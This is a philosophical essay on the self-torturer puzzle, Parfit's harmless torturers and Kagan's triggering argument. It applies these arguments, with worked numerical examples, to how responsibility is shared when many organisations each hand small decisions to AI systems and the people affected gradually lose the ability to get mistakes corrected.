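Alice wouldn't notice this difference by switching between the two settings a few times. She would need about 12,000 reports at each setting before the gap was twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance. At one report every ten seconds, that would take about 33 hours per setting. The difference is still real, and there must be such a difference somewhere on the dial, because if the probabilities never changed from one setting to the next, Alice would be as comfortable at 1,000 as at 0.

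Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that this does not require her to have unlimited powers of perception. They give the example of a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. As the voltage rises by tiny amounts, the reading stays at 0 for a long time and then changes to 1, so one tiny increase changes the reading even though the meter is crude.

They also allow that Alice might never be able to tell two settings apart when she tries them one after the other, because what she feels may depend on what she felt just before. She might report "very great pain" 49 per cent of the time at 750 and 51 per cent at 751 when each directly follows setting 0, but 50 per cent at both when she alternates between them. Her memory might also blur one experience into the next. In either case, the comparison sessions would mislead her about what happens as she goes up the whole dial.

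This refutes the idea that every step is painless, but it doesn't show that any step is a bad bargain, since a one-point rise in the chance of slight discomfort could easily be worth $10,000.

### Ignoring a small cost a thousand times

Erik Carlson revised the puzzle in 1996 to take account of this. In his version a step may perceptibly increase discomfort, but so slightly that $10,000 always outweighs it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that anyone who reasons this way is using a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. People comparing two options on several dimensions often look for a dimension on which the options are nearly alike, ignore it, and decide on the others.

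The shortcut can produce a circle with as few as three options. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from Tversky, in which an employer compares three job applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer treats a difference of 1 as no difference, and gives more weight to intelligence when the differences in both intelligence and experience are large. The employer therefore treats X and Y as equally intelligent and prefers X for experience, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 2 in intelligence, so the employer prefers Z to X. No single judgement is unusual, but the preferences form a circle because the employer ignores intelligence in the first two comparisons and counts it in the third.

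On this diagnosis, the self-torturer compares pain and money separately at each step. He never asks whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain, because he has already dismissed that pain as too small to consider. He does this a thousand times, and the pain he left out shows up when he compares setting 1,000 with setting 0.

Voorhoeve and Binmore don't think the shortcut is foolish in general, since it saves effort and isn't exploited in most situations. Where it is, they recommend comparing every setting with the same distant one. Alice could ask how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, and the answer might be $60,000. She might pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749, which gives 749 a figure of −$50,000. Setting 11 is then better than 749, and the best setting is the one with the highest figure. Because each setting has a single figure,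 the ranking can't be circular. She should repeat the exercise from another starting point, such as 1,000, and reconsider any judgements that disagree.

Tversky found that people generally thought they had made a mistake when he told them that their choices were circular, which supports the diagnosis. But Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that someone who knows this may still feel drawn to the same choices, and Quinn could say that this person has seen nothing wrong with any of those choices. The recommended method can't settle the matter either, because it gives each setting a number, and Quinn disputes that numbers can represent these preferences.

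### Adding up the steps

If such numbers exist, it is easy to prove that some step is harmful. Let V(*n*) be the overall value of stopping at setting *n*, with pain and money both included. The change from the first setting to the last is the sum of the changes at each step:

V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)]

On the right, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative too. The brackets can't all be above their average, so if the whole series loses 1,000 units over 1,000 steps, at least one step must lose 1 unit or more.

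A weaker conclusion doesn't require numbers. If every setting is at least as good as the one before, then by transitivity the last is at least as good as the first. So anyone who thinks setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0 must accept that some setting isn't at least as good as the one before.

Suppose each step brings a gain of 1, and the harm of being at setting *n* is *n*²/500. The extra harm of step *n* is then (2*n* − 1)/500.

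| Setting | Total gain | Total harm | Net value | Net effect of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 | +0.002 |
| 251 | 251 | 126.002 | 124.998 | −0.002 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | −0.998 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −2.998 |

The net value peaks at 125 after step 250. As in the agency's example, the first step past the peak does almost no harm. But the average loss over the whole series is 1 per step, and every step from 501 onwards loses more than that. Each of those later steps harms the man more than twice as much as it benefits him, so they aren't small in any sense that matters to his choice.

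Chappell's *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) uses the averaging argument against Quinn's defenders. If 100 equal increments of pain are together worse than 100 payments are good, then on average an increment is worse than a payment is good. The first few increments might still be worth taking, because the first $10,000 does more for a person than the hundredth, but the hundredth increment can't be.

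Quinn's own story implies something similar. The man would return the whole $10 million to be rid of the pain, so if pain and money are measured on one scale, the average increment must be worse than the average payment is good. An increment he can't feel could be that bad because he will have the extra pain for life. Over 30 years, $10,000 comes to about 91 cents a day, and it is much less obvious that he should accept even slightly more constant pain for that.

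In *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), Chappell removes the complication about money by replacing the $10,000 for each turn of the dial with a short burst of euphoria. Both the euphoria and the extra pain are the same every time, so if 1,000 turns are a terrible bargain, each turn is too, including the first. When a commenter doubted that pleasure keeps its value however much of it one has, Chappell replaced the euphoria with relief from a daily migraine lasting an hour. The commenter at first thought this would work but later rejected it on similar grounds.

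Chappell's other objection is about what the man wants. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, suggest that he wants a relatively pain-free life, which no single step ruins. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell says he thinks our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded". Suppose that a life stops clearly counting as relatively pain-free after 19 increments and clearly fails to count after 25. It would be odd to mind the last 6 increments more than the first 19 merely because an English phrase stops clearly applying during them. This seems right about pain, but not about binary desires, such as the desire of Elson's shepherd to have a finished cairn.

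### What a defender of Quinn rejects

The sum is correct, so a defender of Quinn has to reject V. On this view, no single quantity measures how good each setting is for the man. How good 301 is depends on what he compares it with. Compared with 300, he has $10,000 more and feels no extra pain. Compared with 0, he has a fortune but is in a great deal of pain. Both comparisons are correct, but they need not combine into a single ranking of the settings.

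White accepts this, and relies on a principle that Tenenbaum and Raffman call non-segmentation. According to the principle, if the man faced a single choice between setting 300 for life with the matching fortune and setting 301 for life with $10,000 more, he may reasonably take 301. The same goes for any other neighbouring pair. White thinks that anyone who denies the principle denies that there is a puzzle.

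The two sides disagree about whether the man should ever refuse a single step. In the worked example he should refuse to go from 600 to 601, even if it is the only choice he faces, because the step adds more than 2 units of pain for 1 unit of money. Defenders of Quinn find it incredible that he should refuse $10,000 to avoid something he can't feel. Their opponents reply that this incredulity comes from looking at one pair at a time, which is when similarity misleads people. The opponents have the stronger case, though this is a judgement about what each side has to give up and not a proof. They can explain why each step looks attractive even if some steps are mistakes, while defenders have to abandon a rule that people rely on whenever they rank more than two options.

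A less radical defender could keep transitivity and deny that pain and money always have an exact rate of exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a similar problem. Suppose option A+ is slightly better than A, but neither is better than, worse than or exactly as good as B. Someone could exchange A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither exchange is a mistake in itself, but the person ends up with something worse than they started with. This shows how a series can end worse than it began even though no single step makes things worse, but it doesn't show that each step is an improvement, as Quinn claims.

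### What would make every handover harmless

A public authority can have cyclic preferences too. Portmore imagines an official who decides how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever the number, she would rather order one fewer, yet she prefers ordering everyone to ordering no one. Managers of the agency with 1,000 kinds of decision might approve each handover because it saves money and changes nothing noticeable, yet still prefer state 0 to state 1,000. They would have to be right about each step for no handover to be harmful.

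Quinn's reason for thinking every step worth taking is less convincing for handovers to AI than for the self-torturer. The electric current harms the man only through what he feels, so a difference he can't feel seems harmless. But if a handover makes it slightly harder for a claimant to get a wrong decision corrected, the claimant has lost some control, even if nobody notices.

The agency might well not notice. Suppose that 5 per cent of benefit decisions are wrong in state 0, and that each handover adds 0.02 percentage points. Auditors would need roughly 9.5 million cases from each of two neighbouring states to detect the effect of one handover, using the same test as for Alice's reports. By state 500, 15 per cent of decisions are wrong, and auditors would very probably see the difference if they compared 200 cases from that state with 200 from state 0. This is like the self-torturer comparing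 every setting with a distant one, but it works only if the agency has kept its records from state 0. The self-torturer can also feel setting 0 again every week and try out setting 1,000 before he starts, whereas the agency cannot return to its first state or try out its last one in advance.

The managers also have to consider what each handover leads to. In the worked example, moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.962 if the series stops there. If taking step 10 means the agency will certainly go on to 1,000, the managers are choosing between a net value of about 8.8 and a loss of 1,000. Portmore shows that the self-torturer gets contradictory advice, because he should advance judged by the best he could do afterwards but stay put judged by what he would in fact do. Portmore rejects both ways of comparing. If one handover makes the next at all more likely, the agency has reason to count some of the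 later harm against the early step.

Incommensurable values give the managers a better defence. Suppose the agency hands over appeals and then inspections, and there are two equally defensible ways to weigh the results. If appeals matter most, the first handover loses 3 units and the second gains 1. If inspections matter most, the first gains 1 and the second loses 3. Together, the handovers lose 2 units on either weighing, so the pair is definitely harmful. But each is harmful on only one weighing, so neither is definitely harmful by itself.

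This can hold throughout the series only if the weighings differ in where they place the harm, not just in its overall size. If reasonable people multiplied the harm in the worked example by anything from 0.75 to 1.5, they would disagree about steps 168 to 333, but all would agree that step 334 and every later step does more harm than good.

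## The harmless torturers: who does wrong when nobody makes a noticeable difference?

The self-torturer takes all thousand steps himself and suffers all the pain. When a society hands decisions to AI, many people take the steps, and most of the losses fall on others. Anyone accused of doing harm can reply that he took only one step and that nobody would have noticed if he hadn't. The British philosopher Derek Parfit tested this reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a collective harm case, in which many acts together do great harm though no single act seems to make the harm worse.

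### Two ways to give a million shocks

McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) retells the case with small changes. A thousand torturers each have their own victim. Each presses a button that gives his victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks for eight hours. Nobody could feel one of these shocks alone, but a thousand together are agony. The torturers then reprogram their buttons so that each press gives one shock to every one of the thousand victims. They all press at once, and every victim suffers the same agony as before. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers, because none of them makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

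Reprogramming the buttons surely doesn't make the men innocent, and Parfit offered two explanations of what they do wrong. The first, which can be called the sum explanation, is that pain can get worse by an amount too small for the victim to notice. Each torturer then harms a thousand people slightly, and these harms add up to as much suffering as he caused when he tortured one person. The second, the group explanation, is that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

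### Do tiny harms add up across victims?

Parfit supported the sum explanation with a companion case about a thousand thirsty men who share the water others donate. Each donated pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice, but a full pint each would clearly help. Parfit concluded, by much the same reasoning as Chappell's about the self-torturer, that people can be mistaken about whether their own pain has changed.

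Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, asks what it could mean to rank pains if even the person in pain can misjudge them. The answer is to rank them by the frequencies of pain reports that Voorhoeve and Binmore describe, which would give a measure that doesn't depend on any single judgement.

Her better objection is that the sum explanation is simple only because the example leaves out the difficulties. In the example, everyone knows what causes the pain and that the other torturers press their buttons, and pain is the only harm. Real agents often don't know whether the other acts have happened, and can deny that those acts occurred. Between 1951 and 1962, fallout from American nuclear tests reached about 400,000 servicemen. Thousands of them or their survivors later claimed that radiation had caused injuries and deaths, but Shrader-Frechette reports that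 courts awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants had difficulty proving that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had occurred.

She would count an increase in risk as a harm. A shock that adds no pain may still bring the victim closer to the point at which the next one hurts. Her view also covers painless harms, such as exposure to a chemical that makes cancer more likely. Where nobody can trace the cause, she points to a Michigan case about the drug DES, in which the court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. Her proposal suits real cases better than Parfit's, but it needs some connection between a small act and a later harm, and a critic who denies that any single shock matters will question whether that connection exists.

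McMahan doubts the sum explanation for a different reason. He sets aside the problem of imperceptible pain by assuming that a victim can just barely feel one shock, and then varies how a thousand people distribute a million shocks:

| Case | Each person gives | Each victim receives | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Torturers | 1,000 shocks to one victim | 1,000 shocks | 1,000 |
| Harmless Torturers | 1 shock to each of 1,000 victims | 1,000 shocks | 1,000 |
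| Contributors | 2 shocks to each of 500 victims | 500 shocks | 2,000 |
| Inflictors | 1 shock to each of 1,000 victims | 1 shock | 1,000,000 |

An Inflictor causes the same total suffering as a Harmless Torturer, but her act is much less serious because a million people are each mildly annoyed and nobody is in agony. McMahan finds it hard to think her equally bad even if she had five thousand victims. He concludes that each victim's total suffering also matters, so a tiny pain is worse to inflict on someone already in agony. He tentatively puts the Contributors slightly below the Harmless Torturers.

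### Elga's discomfort machine

A torturer might still insist that he left nobody worse off. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, tries to refute him while assuming as little as possible. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine connected to one victim runs at a level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 causes horrible discomfort, but the victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. Only the victim's well-being is at stake. Someone who thinks he may raise his hand because it makes no difference relies on two claims:

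- **No Threshold:** no level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- **Permissible:** when only one person's well-being is at stake, an act is permissible if it leaves that person no worse off however things turn out.

Elga proves that these can't both be true. Imagine a fair draw of a number from 1 to 1,000, and two tickets that determine the victim's level:

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | … | 1,000 |
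|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | level 0 | level 1 | … | level 999 |
| Ticket B | level 1 | level 2 | … | level 1,000 |

Whatever the number, ticket B gives the level just above ticket A's. If No Threshold is true, B never leaves the victim worse off, so by Permissible anyone may choose B for the victim over A. Elga adds the premise that if this choice is permissible, B isn't worse for the victim than A. But B clearly is worse. Both tickets give each level from 1 to 999 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 1-in-1,000 chance is of no discomfort with A and horrible discomfort with B. So No Threshold and Permissible can't both be true, and the torturer's defence depends on both.

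This proof is harder to reject than the telescoping sum, because it doesn't require a number for how bad each level is, or even transitivity. Someone who accepts Quinn's cyclic preferences would have to say that the victim has no reason to prefer ticket A. The proof also works with different theories of vagueness, because it doesn't identify which level is worse than the one below it.

Elga claims only to have refuted the argument that raising a hand is guaranteed to make no difference. Whether a small chance of making a difference is enough to make an act wrong is a separate question, on which Shelly Kagan and Julia Nefsky disagree.

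### Wrong as part of a group

The group explanation doesn't require any individual to make a difference. It looks right when two snipers shoot a man in the heart at the same instant. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither sniper made a difference, but they obviously killed him together.

The group explanation works less well when there is only one agent. Suppose a thousand people are each about to suffer natural pain equal to 999 shocks, and a man McMahan calls the Single Torturer gives each of them one actual shock as well. He acts alone, so the group explanation doesn't imply that he acts wrongly. Parfit at first recommended the group explanation partly because many people think this man does nothing wrong. In a later printing he asked how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects "jointly with other agents, or with Nature", and said he preferred to appeal to the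 effects of single acts. McMahan agrees that collaboration doesn't matter in itself, and thinks the man acts as wrongly as a Harmless Torturer.

It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. If one torturer's act makes no difference to the agony, it isn't clear why he counts among those who cause it. Nefsky recounts in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit proposed rules for membership and later admitted that they excluded the acts he wanted to include. Christopher Kutz offers a different rule, under which people take part in a joint project when they intend to do their part in it. Nefsky replies with the example of a torturer who works out that one turn of the dial changes nothing, and then turns it for fifty dollars. He may intend only to earn the money. Kutz accepts that some harms, including much environmental damage, involve no joint project.

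Garrett Cullity argues that if a group ought to prevent some harm, it is unfair for one member to leave the work to the others. Nefsky imagines several people pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, is only as strong as a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't move the car any faster or spare the others any effort, so Nefsky doubts that it can be his fair share of the work. Someone might donate water to show solidarity with the thirsty men, but wearing a T-shirt with a slogan would show it just as well. Nefsky concludes that neither participation nor fairness can solve the problem alone, because each assumes that the individual's act isn't useless.

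Wieland and van Oeveren try to avoid this by making participation depend on a physical contribution. They say that anyone who adds water to the shared cart takes part in relieving the thirst, whatever they intend, if enough others add water too. They also count groups that are merely possible. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that this would give her a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if everyone in the city crowded onto it. She thinks they could drop these groups, but that their view would still appeal only to readers who already assume that the extra water is useful.

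### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Most voters don't expect their vote to decide the election, yet they think it contributes to the result. As Asker (2023) explains in *The problem of collective impact*, Nefsky holds that an act could help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, it is possible that the outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and also possible that it will happen partly because enough people do.

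Asker illustrates what this excludes with a sinking ship whose passengers bail it out with buckets. If infallible pumps will start in time, the ship is certain to survive and no bucketful helps, even if the passengers empty the ship before the pumps start.

In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), Nefsky argues that the resulting duty is usually to act "enough of the time", not on every occasion. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV several times a day and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms. Green, who rarely drives or travels. If each takes a pleasure drive that produces the same emissions, an account that judges each drive separately by its expected harm must treat the two drives alike, although Ms. Lavish seems to be doing wrong and Ms. Green doesn't. Nefsky thinks we need to look at what a person does over time.

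Asker argues that Nefsky's account has the same three faults Nefsky criticised in rival solutions: it gives reasons that minor convenience could outweigh, it doesn't cover all the relevant cases, and it doesn't explain why people should do the particular act in question. The first fault is the most serious for anyone deciding about automation, because a manager may accept that keeping one human reviewer could help and still not know whether that is worth the reviewer's salary.

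Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, keeps the idea that expected harm makes an act wrong, but doesn't hold everyone else's acts fixed. Suppose a victim never notices one extra press but always notices two. Each press then belongs to many pairs that the victim can feel. If another torturer might or might not press, a torturer who presses contributes to expected harm together with that person. In general, Spiekermann looks for the smallest sets of acts that together make a noticeable difference.

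Surprisingly, Spiekermann thinks the last torturer may press his button if the other 999 have already pressed theirs and can't undo it, because no set containing his act can still make a noticeable difference. For the same reason, he thinks someone may pour a pint of water into a great flood whose volume is already certain. McMahan, by contrast, thinks it wrong to add even a tiny pain to someone's agony. Spiekermann calls his proposal a sketch, and it leaves open how to measure expected harm when a noticeable set has fifty members and the other 49 probably won't all do the same thing.

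### Stopping one torturer or all of them

McMahan mainly asks how much harm a defender may do to the torturers to stop them. The answer depends on what the other torturers are doing. If a defender can stop only one Harmless Torturer, killing him would be disproportionate, because the victims would still receive 999 shocks each. Even breaking his fingers might be too much. If the defender can only kill all thousand or do nothing, McMahan thinks killing them is permissible and each is liable to be killed. If someone has already stopped 999 of them, the last is no worse than an Inflictor.

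Each torturer intends the same thing and presses the same button throughout, so what he deserves stays the same, but the harm a defender may do to him changes. Some philosophers reply that a man who causes only trivial pains is never liable to be killed. McMahan answers that the original torturers could then escape serious defensive harm by reprogramming their buttons. But he accepts a similar loophole when a thousand torturers share a single victim, because killing them all to spare that person eight hours of agony would take away 30,000 to 50,000 years of life in total.

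He also describes Hopeful Torturers, who press their buttons because they have heard that others might do the same. They can't communicate or be sure that anyone else will. He thinks their acts are as wrong as those of the Harmless Torturers, though each may be less culpable.

### A town with a thousand organisations

None of these philosophers was discussing AI, but it is possible to apply their accounts to a handover by many separate organisations. Suppose that a thousand banks, landlords, insurers, clinics and public offices serve the same town. Each hands one kind of decision about residents to an AI system, which makes it slightly harder for residents to get mistakes put right. When all of them have done so, residents can't get anything put right. Nobody chose that result. The accounts would hold different people responsible:

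| Account | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Parfit's sum explanation | Every organisation, for its small harms to all the residents it affects |
| Parfit's group explanation | Every member of the group, if there is a way to say who belongs |
| Kutz | Only those who intend to take part in a joint project, such as a shared automation scheme |
| Shrader-Frechette | Every organisation that raises the risk, perhaps by market share |
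| McMahan | Anyone who knowingly adds to a serious loss |
| Spiekermann | Anyone who acts while enough of the others could still choose differently |
| Nefsky | Anyone who does too little over time to prevent a loss that is still preventable |

The accounts disagree most about latecomers. For McMahan, an organisation that automates after residents have lost most of their power to complain does something worse than one that automates when they have lost none, if each adds the same amount to the loss. For Spiekermann, the last organisation does nothing wrong if the other 999 can't go back. A thousand firms can't all truthfully use this excuse at the start, because each of them is still free to choose, though many would probably like to say that their rivals will automate anyway.

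Ordinary users would mostly bear little blame. On Nefsky's account, a resident who lets an assistant fill in one form needn't have done anything wrong, while an office that removes every human reviewer over ten years probably has. If 400 of the organisations buy the same system from a large AI supplier, the supplier's decision about whether a human can overrule it isn't a small contribution, and neither is a regulator's decision to require a right of appeal. So the supplier and the regulator can't use the torturers' excuse that their own acts make no noticeable difference.

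McMahan's argument about defence has a parallel here too. Forcing one landlord to pay a lot to keep human reviewers would do residents little good if the other 999 organisations carried on. A rule that bound all 1,000 could justifiably impose a higher cost on each. But McMahan relies on the torturers' malice, and a landlord who is trying to keep rents down isn't malicious. The rule would have to be justified by the greater harm it prevents at a reasonable cost, not by the landlord's being liable to suffer for what he has done.

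The torturers also know exactly what they are producing together, and they want it, whereas the organisations may not know how many others are automating. The organisations are more like people who don't know that anyone is connected to the machine than like the Hopeful Torturers. Their ignorance reduces their blame, though less so for an AI developer that has published warnings about a gradual loss of control. It may also give them a duty to find out what they are producing together, which the torturers already know.

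The biggest difference is that automation does good. Elga's proof assumes that only the victim's well-being is at stake, but automation may also bring residents faster decisions and lower prices. The best number of handovers is therefore probably not zero, although it would be best if no torturer pressed his button. Suppose that each handover saves its organisation 1 unit and that *n* handovers together do *n*²/600 units of harm, as in the agency's example, but that the harm now falls equally on all thousand organisations. The best total is again 300 handovers. Even the last of the thousand, which does about 3.3 units of harm overall, does only 0.0033 units of harm to the organisation that makes it and saves that organisation 1 unit. Each organisation therefore gains by going ahead, whatever the others do. If they all go ahead, each ends up about 0.67 units worse off than if none had.

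Each organisation in this example has a reason to automate even if its managers recognise the small harms and judge them correctly, because it keeps the whole saving and shares the harm with the other 999. Persuading the managers that small harms are real would therefore not be enough to stop them. They would need an agreement or a rule that limits automation to 300 organisations, and a fair way to choose which ones.

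## The chicken order: does each step carry a share of the risk?

Elga's proof shows that someone who raises a hand for the discomfort machine can't be sure of doing no harm. It leaves open how much a small chance of doing harm should count. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks we should multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, however small, and add up the results. For a typical act in a crowd, this expected harm is about the average harm per act. If he is right, a manager can't defend the agency's 548th handover by pointing out that it will almost certainly change nothing.

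Kagan writes for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, which makes collective harm especially awkward for them. He imagines factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any single factory. One molecule makes nobody ill, but thousands of factories together make many people ill. Each owner seems to have the same excuse as the torturers.

### A crate of 25

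A supermarket butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold another 25. Kagan adds an imaginary light above the counter, which is green most of the time, turns yellow after 24 sales and flashes red at the 25th. Customers who see green can buy a chicken without affecting any other bird, but those who see yellow know that their purchase will trigger an order, and that a farm will then raise and kill another 25.

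No shop has such a light. Customers know only that each purchase has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected harm of buying one is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale. Kagan assumes that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than its eater enjoys the meal. Buying one is therefore expected to do more harm than good, although 24 out of 25 purchases do no harm.

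The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a shop that orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales gives each customer a 1-in-*T* chance of causing *T* deaths, which is one expected death whatever *T* is. More generally, suppose that *n* acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and that each is equally likely to be the one that triggers the harm. Each act then has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. So if the acts together do more harm than good, each act does more expected harm than good.

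Kagan then corrects a simplification. Suppose 67 chickens sell in one day and the butcher orders two crates. If the 50th customer had not bought a chicken, the next customer would have become the 50th, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. Nobody's purchase made a difference that day. If exactly 50 had sold, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by not buying. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

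The correction affects what people can say afterwards. Suppose that in the town with a thousand organisations, residents lose the power to get mistakes put right once 600 have automated. If 667 automate, each of them, including the 600th, can truthfully say that residents would have lost that power anyway. If exactly 600 automate, any one of them could have prevented the loss by not automating. Beforehand, no organisation could know which case it would be in.

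### The price of a step

For the agency, suppose that losing control would do 1,000,000 units of harm, that exactly one of the 1,000 handovers triggers the loss, and that each is equally likely to be the trigger. Each handover then carries an expected harm of 1,000 units. A handover that saves 800 units will look harmless to whoever approves it, because nothing bad follows 999 times in 1,000. But all 1,000 handovers together would save 800,000 units and do 1,000,000 units of harm.

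Splitting the handovers into smaller steps doesn't make them more worthwhile. If the managers split each handover into ten, each piece has an expected harm of 100 and saves 80. The risk of any one piece is easier to ignore, but the ratio of expected harm to savings is unchanged.

Kagan accepts that the calculation depends on the customer not knowing whether their purchase will trigger an order. He imagines an association of chicken-eaters phoning a customer with proof that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. The customer's purchase would be the 67th, so it would trigger no order and harm no chicken. Kagan concludes that a consequentialist has no objection to it unless it encourages other people to buy.

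Similar information would change the agency's calculation. If the managers learned that the threshold lay somewhere among steps 601 to 700, each of those steps would carry an expected harm of 10,000, and the other 900 steps would carry none. Total expected harm would still be 1,000,000, an average of 1,000 a step, but no step would have an expected harm of 1,000. With savings of 800 a step, the agency should make the first 600 handovers, save 480,000 units and stop.

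### People who know where they stand

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks people usually know enough to make Kagan's average the wrong figure. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer might seem to have a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures can see that there is virtually no chance of sales reaching exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

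Budolfson argues that it is a mistake to treat 1 in *n* as the probability of being the trigger when people know something about how far away the trigger is. Supply chains contain buffers that absorb small changes in demand. For example, shops sell outdated meat for dog food, and ranchers facing a bad market may feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer. Even a small buffer, if it is reliable, can make it almost certain that a single purchase will change nothing. Similarly, if reliable polls give one candidate a clear lead, the chance that one vote decides a large election is tiny.

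The T-shirt example is weaker than it looks. Richard prints 20,000 shirts whether he sells none or 18,000, so his usual customers cause no extra printing, individually or together. Chappell, in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), thinks the real complaint against consequentialism is that its verdicts on individuals don't match its verdicts on the group. If people can't bring about a good outcome, a theory is hardly at fault for implying that they shouldn't bother trying. In Richard's case, the verdicts match.

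Suppose instead that Richard would print only 5,000 shirts if monthly sales fell below 10,000. His 15,000 customers now together cause 15,000 extra shirts to be printed, an average of one each. But any one customer's decision is very unlikely to change how many he prints, because sales never come near 10,000. So the average effect per person can differ greatly from the expected effect of one person's act, even when the group clearly does harm.

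Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts that knowledge can have this effect but doubts that real consumers have it. A buffer moves a threshold rather than removing it, and usually makes the eventual change bigger. Someone who knows only that buffers exist knows almost nothing about where the next threshold is, and Hedden argues that not even industry experts could locate the thresholds for chicken. He also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A rancher may keep the same herd this year whatever the price, but lower profits will leave him with a smaller budget next year and may discourage others from entering the business.

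He adds that Kagan's conclusion can hold even if the expected effect doesn't equal the average effect. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the net pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one does more expected harm than good even if it increases the expected number of chickens produced by only about 0.01.

How far the two disagree about a case depends on how much the people in it know. In the town example, residents lose their power to complain once 600 of the thousand organisations have automated, which is a harm of 1,000,000 units. A landlord who automates brings about this harm only if exactly 599 of the other 999 organisations also automate.

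| What the landlord believes about the other 999 | Chance that exactly 599 automate | Expected harm of automating |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each has a 60 per cent chance, independently | about 1 in 39 | about 26,000 |
| Each has a 50 per cent chance, independently | less than 1 in 10 billion | practically 0 |
| Each has a 70 per cent chance, independently | less than 1 in 10 billion | practically 0 |

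If the rate of automation is known, the expected harm is either far above the average or almost nothing, as Budolfson argues. If the landlord doesn't know the rate and thinks every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the chance goes back to exactly 1 in 1,000, which illustrates Hedden's point.

Hedden's position seems the more realistic at the start of a series of handovers to AI, because nobody has located a threshold for loss of control or kept sales figures like Richard's. It becomes less realistic as the series goes on. Once 700 organisations in the town have publicly automated and the residents have visibly lost their power to complain, the remaining 300 know that the town has passed the threshold.

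Budolfson observes that factory farmers could deliberately add waste to their supply chains until no single purchase made any difference. A consequentialist would then have to excuse the buyers, which is an uncomfortable result. Similarly, if an AI supplier quickly signed irrevocable contracts with 700 organisations, the other 300 could sign without doing harm. The supplier's campaign could still be wrong on an expected-harm calculation, because it moves the total by hundreds at a time.

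### Whether there is always a trigger

Parfit's case of the torturers looks different from the chicken counter, because each act seems to make a difference too small for anyone to feel. Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without feeling worse, so he doesn't accept Parfit's view that each torturer does a small harm the victim doesn't notice. He argues, much as Voorhoeve and Binmore do about the self-torturer's dial, that the victim's reports of pain must change somewhere between the first setting and the last, and that what the victim feels has changed at that point too. He concludes that all collective harm cases are triggering cases, some with many small triggers and others with a few large ones.

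Nefsky published a reply the same year, and in *No Free Lunch* Barnett describes the dilemma it raises. If Kagan argues directly from how the victim feels, he treats the sorites paradox as a simple proof that vague boundaries can't exist. If he argues from what the victim says, he has to assume that reports of pain follow sensations perfectly. Hedden explains how they might not, since tissue damage could change a victim's answer without changing the feeling. Nefsky also objected that a setting can feel different from the one before without feeling worse.

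One of Nefsky's counterexamples doesn't involve feelings. An international committee divides a large supply of clean water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. The fair division is roughly half each. Moving a few drops from one community to the other doesn't make the division less fair in any way that matters, but moving enough of them would. In a later summary of her work, Nefsky says that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference.

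Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion without relying on what the victim says. Like Chappell on the self-torturer, he argues from transitivity. If every setting were exactly as painful as the next, the first would be exactly as painful as the last, which it isn't. He says "exactly as fair as" is transitive too, so some drop must change how fair the division is. He doesn't claim to solve the sorites. It may be vague where a mild sensation starts to count as pain, but what matters morally is how painful each setting is.

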